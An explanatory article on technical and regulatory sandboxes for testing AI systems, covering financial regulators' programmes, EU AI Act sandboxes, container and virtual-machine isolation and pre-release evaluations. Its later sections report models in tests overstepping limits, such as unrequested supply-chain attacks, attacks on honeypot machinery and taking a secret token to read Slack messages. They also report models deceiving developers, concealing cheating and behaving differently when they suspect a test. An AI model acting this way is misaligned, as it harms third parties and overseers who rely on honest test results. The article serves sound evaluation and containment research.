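# Technical and regulatory sandboxes for testing AI systems before deployment

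## Two meanings of "sandbox"

In artificial intelligence (AI) testing, a sandbox is a restricted setting for trying out a system before its general release. The word has two meanings. A technical sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what the system can read, change or reach. A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited trial supervised by an authority, which gives guidance and sometimes adjusts the rules. For example, a bank's new chatbot might first run in a technical sandbox, answering invented customers on a machine with no network connection. It might later enter a regulatory sandbox and answer a few hundred real customers while the financial regulator monitors the results.

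A few other terms recur in both settings. An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes largely from training on data, and an AI system is the model together with the software around it. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps, for example to run code or send network requests. Isolation matters more for an agent than for a model that only returns text, because an agent's mistakes can change things directly. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The provider is the person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The competent authority is the public body with legal power to supervise the system or the sector that uses it.

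### From untrusted code to financial products

In computing, the word "sandbox" spread after *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) used it for a low-overhead way of running untrusted code inside a larger program. *A systematic analysis of the science of sandboxing*, a survey in the journal PeerJ Computer Science, dates at least one earlier use in computer security to 1990.

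Databases and desktop publishing programs often load modules from outside developers, and a fault in one module can corrupt the whole program's data. In 1993, the usual remedy was to give each module a separate region of memory behind a hardware barrier, but a call across that barrier could take a hundred to a thousand times as long as an ordinary procedure call. Wahbe and colleagues instead left the module in the shared memory and rewrote its code. They assigned the module a range of addresses, called its "fault domain". Before each write or jump whose target address they could not verify in advance, they inserted two instructions that replaced the upper part of the address with the identifier of the module's range. A faulty instruction still ran, but it could not write or jump outside that range. Their test programs ran 4% slower on average.

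The basic version blocked writes and jumps but not reads. Blocking reads too was possible but slower. This kind of sandbox prohibits only the actions on a specific list and allows everything else.

The later survey included that dependence on a policy in its definition. Of the 101 candidate papers it collected from five leading conferences, 49 used the word "sandbox" and only 14 defined it clearly enough to classify. Some of the 14 described isolation and others the enforcement of rules. The survey combined the two ideas by defining a sandbox as an "encapsulation mechanism" that imposes a security policy on software components. It used "encapsulation" rather than "isolation" because software in a sandbox often has to cooperate with software outside it to be useful. According to the survey, engineers build sandboxes because they can enclose a program that is too complex to vet and vet the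 much simpler enclosure instead. This reason applies well to AI models, whose workings even their developers only partly understand.

Financial regulators took the word "sandbox" from programmers, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes for AI* (2025), a think tank's survey of sandbox programmes. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for financial services, brought the word into regulation with its own programme. The Government Office for Science had recommended the idea, and the Treasury asked the FCA to study its feasibility. In response, the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) described a "safe space" in which businesses could test innovative products and services "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". The main difficulty was that a firm without authorisation had to pay to become authorised before it could find out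 whether any customer wanted its product. Firms that already had authorisation worried more about later enforcement action.

Applications for the first group of firms opened on 9 May 2016, according to a notice on the legal publishing site JD Supra. Sources therefore differ on the starting date. The Datasphere Initiative gives 2015, the year of the FCA's report, while *The Evolution of the FCA Sandbox* (McKee and Troullinou, 2022) gives 2016. The practice itself is older. In 2004, the central bank of the Philippines relaxed its conventional rules to let two telecommunications firms pilot mobile money under close monitoring. *Exploring the boundaries of AI regulatory sandboxes under the AI Act* (Genicot and Guimaraes Moraes, 2025) counts this as an early regulatory sandbox. Formal guidelines on electronic money followed five years after the pilot.

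Regulators kept the programmers' aim of limiting the harm from a failed experiment, but changed the means. In the 1993 scheme, instructions inserted into a program made it impossible for the program to write outside its sandbox. In an FCA test, the firm agrees to limits on the test. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* page describes tests that are typically small and short, with a limited number of consumers. One of the FCA's examples from 2015 was a trial of automated investment advice. Customers could still receive bad advice, but human advisers would review each recommendation before any transaction went through.

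The FCA's 2015 report also proposed a "virtual sandbox", which is much closer to the computing sense. It would be a shared environment where firms could try products on public or pooled data without entering the market. The FCA expected this to pose no risk to customers, but listed as a drawback that firms could not test a product on consumers who were unaware of being in a test.

### Two questions that separate them

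Two features distinguish kinds of sandbox more reliably than a programme's title: whether engineering limits what the system can affect, and whether the trial changes the provider's legal position. Any such legal change, whether a waiver, a modified rule or protection from fines, is regulatory relief. Either feature can be present without the other, and real programmes cover all four possible combinations.

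The FCA's *Digital Sandbox* is an online platform where firms build early prototypes, usually over three to twelve months. It offers more than 300 synthetic, public, anonymised and pseudonymised datasets and a built-in development environment. The FCA lists mentors and a showcase among its features, but no waiver or promise about enforcement. The engineering is modest, and the FCA presents it mainly as protection for the data, but customers are also protected because they don't use prototypes that run only on the platform.

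By contrast, a live test under a waiver relaxes a rule and does not need technical isolation. Under the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox*, the regulator may waive or modify an overly difficult rule for the test, but it cannot waive national or international law. Real consumers use the product in the real market, and disclosure, compensation and limits on scale protect them.

France's data protection authority, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), runs a programme with neither feature. EU data protection law does not let the authority set rules aside, so participants receive only advice. Genicot and Guimaraes Moraes report that CNIL avoids the term "regulatory sandbox" and says only "sandbox". France Travail took part in 2024 with a generative AI tool for jobseekers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, CNIL afterwards recommended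 standardised prompts that discourage people from entering personal details the tool does not need, and filters that catch words pointing to sensitive data.

A self-driving vehicle trial can be a sandbox in both senses. Testbeds for these vehicles sometimes need changes to local traffic rules, and the trial meets both definitions if the site also physically confines the vehicle. It fits the technical sense only loosely, because the barrier is a fence or a closed road outside the computer. If the same vehicle ran on an open street under the same rules, the trial would be a sandbox only in the legal sense.

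| | Legal position unchanged | Legal position changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Engineering limits what the system can affect** | Prototype on the FCA's Digital Sandbox | Self-driving vehicle on an enclosed testbed, under modified traffic rules |
| **No engineered limit** | AI tool for jobseekers in CNIL's advisory sandbox | Financial product in a live FCA test under a waiver |

Definitions differ on whether a purely advisory programme counts as a regulatory sandbox. The legal scholar Ranchordás defines regulatory sandboxes as legal experiments that temporarily waive or modify national rules, and a policy note of the Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD) also includes relief in its definition. For the European Commission, a sandbox must involve a competent authority but need not offer exemptions. The Commission's usage suits AI better because the narrower definition would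 exclude CNIL's programme and the sandboxes that two recent EU laws, the Interoperable Europe Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, encourage without lifting any requirement. Under the wider usage, however, a provider cannot tell from the word "sandbox" whether it will have any protection from penalties.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, follows the wider usage. It defines an AI regulatory sandbox as a controlled framework, under a competent authority, in which providers can develop, train, validate and test an innovative system for a limited time. The provider and the authority first agree on a sandbox plan that sets out the trial's aims, methods, duration and safeguards. The definition does not mention relief from existing rules. By contrast, the US state of Utah makes such relief central to its AI programme and can grant up to two years of "regulatory mitigation", which may include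 exemptions from state law and a cap on fines.

### Who runs them and who bears the risk

The risk in a technical sandbox depends on containment, which means that the system under test cannot affect anything outside its test environment. While containment holds, a failed test wastes some of the testing organisation's time and perhaps damages a machine, but if containment fails, the harm can fall on outsiders who never agreed to take part.

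A regulatory sandbox with live customers exposes them to possible harm from the first day, and the FCA considered four ways to protect them. Firms could test only on customers who had given informed consent, as in a clinical trial. The FCA could set disclosure and compensation requirements case by case. Customers could have the same rights as customers of any authorised firm. Or the firm could have to compensate customers for every loss and show that it had the capital to do so. The FCA preferred to decide case by case, partly because requiring consent could skew the results, since people who know they are in a trial may behave differently and cautious people may not take part. If the FCA promises in a letter not to take enforcement action, the firm's liability to consumers does not change.

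| | Technical sandbox | Regulatory sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| **Who runs it** | The provider or an outside tester | A competent authority, together with the provider |
| **What it limits** | What the system can read, change or reach | The trial's length and scale; sometimes the rules or penalties that apply |
| **Who bears the risk** | The operator, and outsiders if containment fails | The provider, and customers for any loss that nobody makes good |
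| **What it produces** | Logs and measurements of the system's behaviour | Guidance for the provider, a report on the trial, lessons for the authority |

### Neighbouring terms

A testbed is a facility or site for trying out technology, with or without a regulator's involvement. In a living lab, developers work on a product with its future users, in the places where those users live or work. Real-world testing is a temporary trial of a system outside the laboratory, with real users or equipment, before the provider places it on the market. The AI Act allows such testing within a regulatory sandbox and also regulates it as a separate instrument.

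Technical and regulatory sandboxes overlap. Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency, grades test environments by how close they are to reality. The least realistic are laboratories that examine single technical properties, followed by closed simulations and then real-world testbeds, where people use the product much as they would after release. A technical sandbox for AI usually belongs with the laboratories and simulations. A regulatory sandbox can involve any of the three, or no test environment.

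Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements before it is sold. Under the AI Act, it applies to high-risk systems, which pose serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers usually assess their own systems, but in a limited number of cases an independent "notified body" does so. If the system passes, the provider affixes the CE mark and issues a declaration of conformity. A sandbox may supply evidence for the assessment but does not replace it.

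A regulatory sandbox can offer less in AI than in finance. A financial firm generally needs a licence before it can operate, and a sandbox can relax part of that requirement during the trial. Genicot and Guimaraes Moraes point out that most AI providers in the EU need no prior permission from a regulator, so a sandbox has no such requirement to relax for them.

The term "digital sandbox" is even looser. The FCA's Digital Sandbox, permanent since August 2023, is the data platform described above. The UK's Digital Securities Sandbox is a regulatory scheme in which firms test the issuance, trading and settlement of securities on distributed ledgers within a modified legal framework, according to the ScaleUp Institute's *Scaleup programmes*. Ciarravano and Seferi, in *Cybersecurity Of and Through Regulatory Sandboxes*, describe a Digital Health Sandbox in Massachusetts, where MITRE provides synthetic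 health data and can test medical devices for cyber vulnerabilities. In Singapore's Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox, developers, companies that deploy AI and outside testers work together on common evaluation methods.

Loose use of the term also affects counts of sandboxes. The Datasphere Initiative counted 66 sandboxes for data, AI or technology worldwide as of January 2025, including 31 national ones for AI innovation. Its survey covers regulatory sandboxes, "operational" ones that give participants access to pooled data, and hybrids of the two. Readers cannot tell from the total alone how many authorities grant any relief, or how many AI systems have been tested in isolation.

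## How an isolated test environment works

An AI agent being tested needs files to edit, commands to run and often other computers to contact, and the tester has to keep the effects of its actions inside the test. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced AI models, has a well-documented way of doing this. It released its testing framework, Inspect, as open-source software in May 2024 and added plugins for running agents in isolation in August 2025. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, existing sandboxes were too limited. Some, for example, could run Python code securely but gave the agent no access to files or the internet. AISI also helped other testers adopt the plugins, including the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the research organisations Apollo Research and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research).

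### One test from start to finish

To test whether an agent can break into a badly secured server, testers often use a capture-the-flag task, in which the agent has to find a secret piece of text, the "flag", on a machine set up for the exercise.

The tester first describes the task, known in Inspect as a "sample". A sample consists of instructions for the model, the correct answer, any files the task needs and a description of the machines in the sandbox. Two machines are enough here. The agent works from one, and the other, the "victim", holds the flag. AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of the Inspect documentation, uses much the same arrangement as an example.

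Inspect then starts each machine from an image, a stored copy of an operating system with its software already installed. It copies the flag onto the victim and runs a setup script if the tester has supplied one. The tester can also add mock services at this stage. If the agent is supposed to query a company database, for example, the tester can add a third machine with an imitation database of invented records. Each sample gets its own machines, even when many samples share one description, so nothing left over from one attempt can affect another. The tester can also limit what each machine uses, for example to one processor core and half a gigabyte of memory.

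The model runs outside the sandbox, usually on its developer's servers. Inspect also runs outside and passes messages between the model and the sandbox. It sends the model the instructions and a list of tools, and the model returns a tool call as text, such as a command to list the files in a folder. Inspect runs the command in the sandbox and sends the output back to the model, which chooses its next step. This cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit.

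AISI gives security as one reason for this design, since nothing happens in the sandbox unless Inspect starts it from outside. The design also lets the sandbox run without a network connection, because the model's replies do not have to travel into it directly. However, a tool's own code runs in Inspect's main process, and only the commands it sends to the sandbox run there. The standard shell tool sends its commands to the sandbox. The web search tool does not use the sandbox, so it still works when the sandbox is offline.

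The program that passes these messages, often called the agent loop, can also run inside the isolated machine. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried both arrangements in Claude Cowork, a desktop product for office work. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the first version ran the loop inside a virtual machine, so no outside component could grant an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic then moved the loop out, leaving only code execution inside, and considers the effect on security minimal.

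Inspect logs the exchange as it happens. It also limits how much output a command can return, because a program that never stops printing could stall the test. By default, the built-in sandboxes keep only the last 10 megabytes of each output stream and drop the rest without reporting an error. A tester who needs the full output must have the command write it to a file, and Inspect can read files of up to 100 megabytes by default.

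At the end, a scorer grades the attempt. For a capture-the-flag task, it can compare the model's answer with the flag. For a programming task, it can run commands in the sandbox to check whether the agent's program works. Inspect then deletes the machines and their networks, although a tester can keep them to find out why an agent got stuck.

Testers repeat this cycle many times because the same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI researchers used Inspect and the sandboxing plugins to run nine models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. Each model attempted each task ten times, producing 6,390 samples in total. Many of the transcripts were longer than 10,000 words.

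### How strong each layer is

The test machine may be a real computer, a software imitation of one, or an isolated part of one. These options differ mainly in which kernel, the core of an operating system, the agent uses. Programs use requests called system calls to have the kernel do what they cannot do alone, such as opening a file or sending data over a network. Code that takes control of a kernel controls everything running on it, so the strength of a sandbox depends heavily on which kernel handles the agent's system calls.

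A container has the weakest boundary of the common options. *Security Standard Containerisation*, from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, describes containers as isolated user spaces on a shared host. Each container has its own view of files and programs, but all of them use the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design for an agent sandbox, concludes that a kernel bug that affects one container affects them all. Containers start quickly and run almost any software, so they are the usual choice for routine tests. Two of the three plugins in AISI's toolkit use containers, the Docker plugin for simple set-ups and the Kubernetes plugin for larger ones that have to scale with demand. AISI leaves it to users to install security updates for the container software and the host. It also advises against relying on a restricted user account inside the container to hold back a capable model.

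A user-space kernel is an ordinary program that does the work of a kernel, adding a barrier between the agent and the host's kernel. The best-known example, gVisor, intercepts the agent's system calls and answers them itself, so the agent can't directly reach a flaw in the host's kernel. This extra step makes system calls slower. Anthropic uses gVisor when Claude runs code for claude.ai users.

A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own complete operating system. A control program called a hypervisor isolates it from the host and from other virtual machines. According to lecture notes from Rutgers University, this isolation extends through the operating system, unlike a container's. Google Cloud describes the hypervisor as "a relatively strong security boundary" for untrusted code. AISI's toolkit has a third plugin for high-risk evaluations, which runs virtual machines through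 a system called Proxmox.

Full virtual machines can start slowly and use a lot of computing resources. A micro virtual machine, or microVM, keeps the separate kernel but removes most of the imitated hardware. Firecracker, a program for running microVMs, starts one in a few hundred milliseconds, according to *Tracekit Box*. Kata Containers puts each container inside a lightweight virtual machine, so testers can keep their existing container images.

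*Airlock* (2026) proposes running a second virtual machine alongside the agent's. All of the agent's network and storage traffic must pass through it. Both machines run in trusted execution environments, which use hardware to isolate them from the rest of the computer, including the host's own software. The designers measured a slowdown of less than 15% for file operations and small network messages, but network bandwidth fell by half or more. They argue that typical agent tasks rarely need the lost bandwidth.

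The strictest option is a physically separate network, often called an air gap, with no link to any other system. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, treats physical separation as key to keeping government systems of different classifications apart, and warns in its security manual that current virtualisation technology cannot guarantee separation. Inspect can run on an air-gapped machine if the tester installs the images and tools beforehand. The model must also be on the isolated network, which rules out models offered only over the internet.

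| Layer | What answers the agent's system calls | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel, shared with other containers | A flaw in that kernel affects every container |
| User-space kernel | A program that stands in for the host's kernel | Slower system calls |
| Virtual machine or microVM | A separate kernel, kept apart by a hypervisor | More memory and slower starts; some hardware and software will not work |
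| Physically separate network | A computer with no link to other systems | The model and all software have to be on site |

General UK government advice is consistent with this ordering but does not address AI agents specifically. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published guidance on containers in February 2024. According to LexisNexis (2024), it explains how businesses can build container images from trusted software only, run them securely and protect the data they expose, and what to expect from a cloud provider. The NCSC's predecessor, CESG, published advice on virtual machines in 2014, which the government has since withdrawn. *Cloud Security Guidance Separation* said that cloud companies usually keep customers apart with a hypervisor and sometimes with separate hardware. The stronger forms of separation, in which it placed more confidence, were hardware-supported virtualisation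 and independently assured products.

The ranking rests mainly on how the layers are built, and there are fewer tests of how well each one contains AI agents. AISI introduced a benchmark for this, SandboxEscapeBench, in March 2026, but it covers only containers. According to *AI Code Sandboxes*, a June 2026 comparison of sandbox software, no equivalent benchmark yet covered gVisor or Firecracker. Configuration matters as much as the choice of layer. Anthropic focused its security review on the components it had written, because other engineers had already spent years hardening gVisor.

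The testing organisation METR has turned these layers into a policy. Its *Isolation Levels* defines two levels for Hawk, its testing platform built on Inspect. "Standard" usually means an ordinary container, and the task's author decides its network access. "Strict" removes most of the container's privileges, moves it onto gVisor or a microVM and lets only the person running the tests grant network access. If Hawk cannot provide one of the strict controls, it does not start the test. The main exception is for tasks that need a graphics processor, which none of METR's stronger layers can use. A tester can run these in ordinary containers, and METR recommends compensating with no internet access, closer monitoring, human approval of actions or dedicated machines.

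### Why network, credentials and shared services need their own limits

An agent in a well-built virtual machine can still cause harm through its connections to the outside, for example by sending a harmful request over the internet. AISI's sandboxing protocol therefore rates isolation on three separate scales: which tools the model may use, how well the host is protected, and what the agent can reach over the network.

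Network access is easiest to limit when it is off by default. Inspect's automatically generated Docker configuration has no network access. A custom configuration replaces this one completely, and Docker allows outgoing internet connections by default, so the tester has to turn network access off again explicitly. If the machines in a test only need to connect to each other, an internal network allows this without giving them a route to the outside. At METR's strict level, the tester lists the permitted websites by exact name, and the agent can reach them only through the two standard ports for web traffic.

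Even a short list of permitted sites can allow more than the tester intended. Anthropic now treats permitting a domain as giving the agent every function available there. For example, a site that the agent needs for reading documents may also accept uploads. Limiting individual requests is therefore safer than limiting destinations alone. In Cowork, Anthropic placed a filter inside the virtual machine that intercepts requests to Anthropic's servers and passes only those carrying the token issued to that virtual machine for the session.

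Tools that run on the model developer's servers need a separate rule. If a developer offers built-in web search, the search runs on the developer's computers, which the sandbox's network settings don't control. METR advises testers to treat such a tool as network access and to leave it off in high-risk tests. Operators of METR's platform can set it to reject requests for these tools at the strict level. The error message does not name the setting that would allow them, because the model under test might read it.

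An agent that holds credentials, such as passwords and access keys, can reach any account they open. The most reliable protection is to keep them out of the sandbox, because an agent cannot leak or misuse a key it doesn't have. Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host computer's key store and gives the virtual machine a weaker token for each session. Anthropic can cancel this token separately. The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* describes a similar arrangement in which the login token stays on the host.

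Shared services are harder to isolate because they serve many tests at once. They include file storage, the computers that run the sandboxes and the gateway that forwards requests to model developers. A change to one can affect unrelated tests. Inspect therefore blocks sandboxes from writing to folders on the host, although a tester can share a folder as read-only or override the block. On METR's platform, permission to use the internet does not give a sandbox access to other sandboxes or to the system that manages them.

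Sharing can also make a control less precise. All tasks in one METR run use the same token for the model gateway, so a tester who wants to forbid built-in web search for one risky task but allow it for the others has to put the risky task in a separate run. These systems also need regular checks. In July 2026, AISI published an account of an exercise in which its engineers used advanced AI models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform.

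### Keeping a record the agent cannot change

Isolation can make an agent harder to observe. Companies that installed Anthropic's Cowork found that their security software, which normally monitors every program on a computer, could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine where Cowork runs. Anthropic responded by letting administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but it concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

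A record is most useful if the agent cannot edit it, so it should be kept outside the sandbox. *Tracekit Box* also signs each decision about what the agent may reach, so an outsider can later check that nobody has altered the record. According to the paper, no other known agent sandbox did this as shipped. In *Airlock*, the second virtual machine keeps the audit trail, and the design aims to preserve earlier evidence even if that machine is compromised.

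Detailed recording can also slow a test down. On the more restrictive networks for METR's Kata microVMs, each program has to wait until the system has recorded its start. In METR's measurements on half a processor, a loop that ran one program after another started about 35 a second, compared with about 410 without the wait. With 64 loops running at once, the difference disappeared. The delay would slow an agent that compiles software one file at a time, and a time limit chosen for ordinary containers could make the agent look less capable than it is.

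### Isolation against realism

Each connection a tester removes makes the test safer but less like the setting where people will use the system. A customer service agent may work with live accounts, external payment services and web pages that change every day. In a fully isolated test, it would see only what the tester put there.

Mock services restore part of this setting. An imitation payment service lets the tester see whether the agent issues an improper refund, without moving any money. But the agent encounters only the errors, delays and odd records that the tester thought to include. Some test environments imitate tools with another AI model. In ToolEmu, an early example that *AI Code Sandboxes* cites, GPT-4 simulated each tool's output from a description of the tool. This makes it easy to try many tools, but the results depend on how well GPT-4 predicts the real tool's behavior.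 Simulating tools this way also doesn't isolate any code that actually runs.

Stronger isolation can also break the task. On one type of microVM that METR uses, web browsers fail to start unless the tester turns off the browser's built-in protection, and older 32-bit programs do not run by default. Memory is fixed in advance, so a program cannot briefly use more. A tester who sees only the final score could mistake these failures for a lack of ability in the AI system. METR therefore recommends doing a small trial run before a large one and checking what the sandbox can reach.

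AISI and METR both match the isolation to the task instead of applying the strictest setting everywhere. At AISI, the senior person responsible for each evaluation and the technical lead choose the isolation level. METR lets a tester raise the level for individual tasks within a run but not lower it. For connections a test requires, METR suggests that a person review the agent's actions live and stop the run if necessary. Live review may not be a sufficient safeguard on its own. Users of Anthropic's coding tool approved about 93% of the permission requests they saw, and Anthropic found that people paid less attention to each request as the number grew.

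Some of AISI's evaluations need outside services, such as code repositories or public websites. These connections make the test more like real use, but they also give the agent a way to send out sensitive information. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that even the internal services supporting a sandbox can reveal to an agent who is testing it. This can make the model recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness and may change how it behaves. Removing the identifying details may not solve the problem, because an unusually empty environment can also suggest a test.

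## What isolated tests can show about behaviour

A tester can only find out whether an agent would attack strangers' computers by giving it the opportunity. No authority could allow that in a trial with real customers or working equipment, because every failure would be a real attack. In an isolated environment, the tester can switch off the agent's safeguards, set a task that it probably can't complete by honest means, and see what it does.

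AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, in this way before its release in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model faced a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In fact there was no network, and other language models wrote the response to every command, so nothing the model did could reach a real system. The precaution was reasonable, since agents with live internet access in another AISI test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

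AISI counted how often GPT-6 Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people will install. Nobody had asked for an attack, and the software was outside the scope of the exercise. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI ran the test without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block such activity in the released product.

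The transcripts also showed that the model often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. In an earlier count, which OpenAI published with the model, the behaviour appeared in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A figure such as 29.2% therefore describes a model in one set-up and does not give the chance of an attack in ordinary use.

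Even so, a failure of this kind is informative, and easier to interpret than a pass. It shows that the model can carry out the attack and, in at least some conditions, does so without being asked.

### The argument from a passed test

Suppose a model gets through a set of such tests without a failure, and its provider concludes that it is safe to release. That conclusion depends on five premises:

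1. The system in the test is the one people will use.
2. The tests resemble the conditions of use.
3. The model behaves the same way when it suspects a test.
4. The score measures the behaviour that matters.
5. There were enough runs to reveal a rare failure.

A model can pass an isolated test and still be dangerous if any of the test's assumptions is false. OpenAI warns more generally in its system card that a test without failures does not establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

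### The tested system and the released one

People use a model together with instructions, filters and tools, and changing any of these can change the model's behaviour. OpenAI measured this in simulated workplaces, where agents handled email, sales and web browsing. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended harmful outcome in 18.8% of tests without a policy on when to ask the user for approval, and in 8.0% with one. For unauthorised transactions alone, the rate fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra's overall rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, so a tester can't assume that a safeguard that helped one model will help another as much.

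Testers often remove safeguards to learn what the model would do if those safeguards failed. A bad result then overstates the danger of the released product, provided its safeguards work. OpenAI made a similar point in December 2026, after two of its models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network. It replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the model had gone on sale with tighter protections, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Understating the danger is a more serious error. If a system passes with its filters on, the tester has learned little about what happens when a user gets around them.

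One remedy is to give testers both the final version of a model and a "railfree" one, as OpenAI did for METR with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to METR (2026). Outside testers don't always get this much access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra.

The product can also change after the test. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and added an appendix on 29 September for "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. An agent that runs continuously encounters situations that single-task tests do not include. AISI found that raising the usual cap on an agent's computing budget changes its measured capability, so a customer who pays for more computation may be using a more capable system than the one tested.

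### Test conditions and real conditions

The December test shows how much a careful simulation can leave out. AISI built "Zero Energy", the network of a fictional research company, with help from a security firm, and did not plant any route for an attacker. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems, starting from a machine with no login credentials. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

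Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the differences between the test network and a real company's. The test network had automated protection on each machine but no security team to respond to an attack. It was small, had no real users and did not use cloud services, which most organisations rely on. AISI had turned off a built-in Windows protection because it worked badly inside the virtual machines, so the isolation itself weakened the target. A faulty router setting also let the models pose as machines inside the network, which gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended.

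Most of these differences made the attack easier, but some may have made it harder. For example, real networks often contain old, neglected systems, and Zero Energy had none. The NCSC's deputy technology chief said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. The result does show that the models can find their own way through defences that nobody designed to be beatable.

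Two tests that appear to measure the same quality can rank models in opposite order. After GPT-5.6 Sol took part in a real break-in during an OpenAI evaluation, OpenAI built a "honeypot" test. The test used the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and included a second copy of the flag in the surrounding test machinery, which was off limits. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none.

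| Test of staying within scope | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's honeypot: attacks on the test machinery | 55.4% | 0% |
| AISI's simulation: supply-chain attacks on outside software | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Both tests gave a model a very hard hacking task and a forbidden shortcut. A provider that had run only the honeypot test would have concluded that the newer model stays within its limits. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to match the honeypot, although its training penalises cheating in general. The models may have learned to avoid one kind of shortcut without learning to avoid the other, but the two set-ups differed in too many ways to be sure. OpenAI also says two planted services provide limited evidence about other tasks.

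Replaying real work is one way to make a test more representative. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. It removed the last step of each conversation and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol produce that step again, while another model simulated the tools. An automated monitor then flagged actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 34 actions by GPT-6 Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, GPT-6 Astra was supposed to investigate duplicate notifications but took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

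To check how realistic the replay was, OpenAI showed a judge model the original and simulated versions of a task and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated version as the real one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. But the tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, and outside customers may use the agent differently. Past tasks also leave out work that people will attempt only once they have a more capable model.

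AISI based its supply-chain test on past incidents, which it considers a valuable guide. According to Help Net Security, AISI also says that how to find failures no earlier model has shown is an urgent and open technical question.

### When a model recognises a test

Recent models are good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript's origin and averaged the answers into a score. They used AUROC to measure how well the scores separated the two groups. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

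The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each commercial model family the newest model did best. These figures measure an ability, but they do not measure how often a model thinks about tests without being prompted, or whether doing so changes its behaviour.

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming, and the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often included statements that it might be in a test. When the researchers varied this awareness, they found that it reduced covert actions and that removing it increased them. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

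Apollo found the same difficulty with GPT-6 Astra a year later. At a high reasoning setting, the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, the figure was 50.6%. GPT-6 Astra rarely misbehaved in Apollo's tests, but OpenAI reports that Apollo concluded the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because of its high awareness of being evaluated and the short testing period.

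A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse than it would in reality, since an attack on an imaginary company hurts nobody. AISI names this as the main limitation of its supply-chain result. GPT-6 Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the 29.2% is much weaker evidence of danger. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated and then acted outside their scope. A model that attacks whenever it believes a target is fake could therefore attack a real one by mistake.

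Counting how often a model writes that it is being tested gives only a minimum estimate of how often it recognises a test. Li and colleagues note that models which do not reason in writing before they answer mention a test less than 1% of the time, but do not clearly behave as though they were unaware of it. Better test results are therefore hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected this. METR added that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection.

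### More realistic tests and checks on internal states

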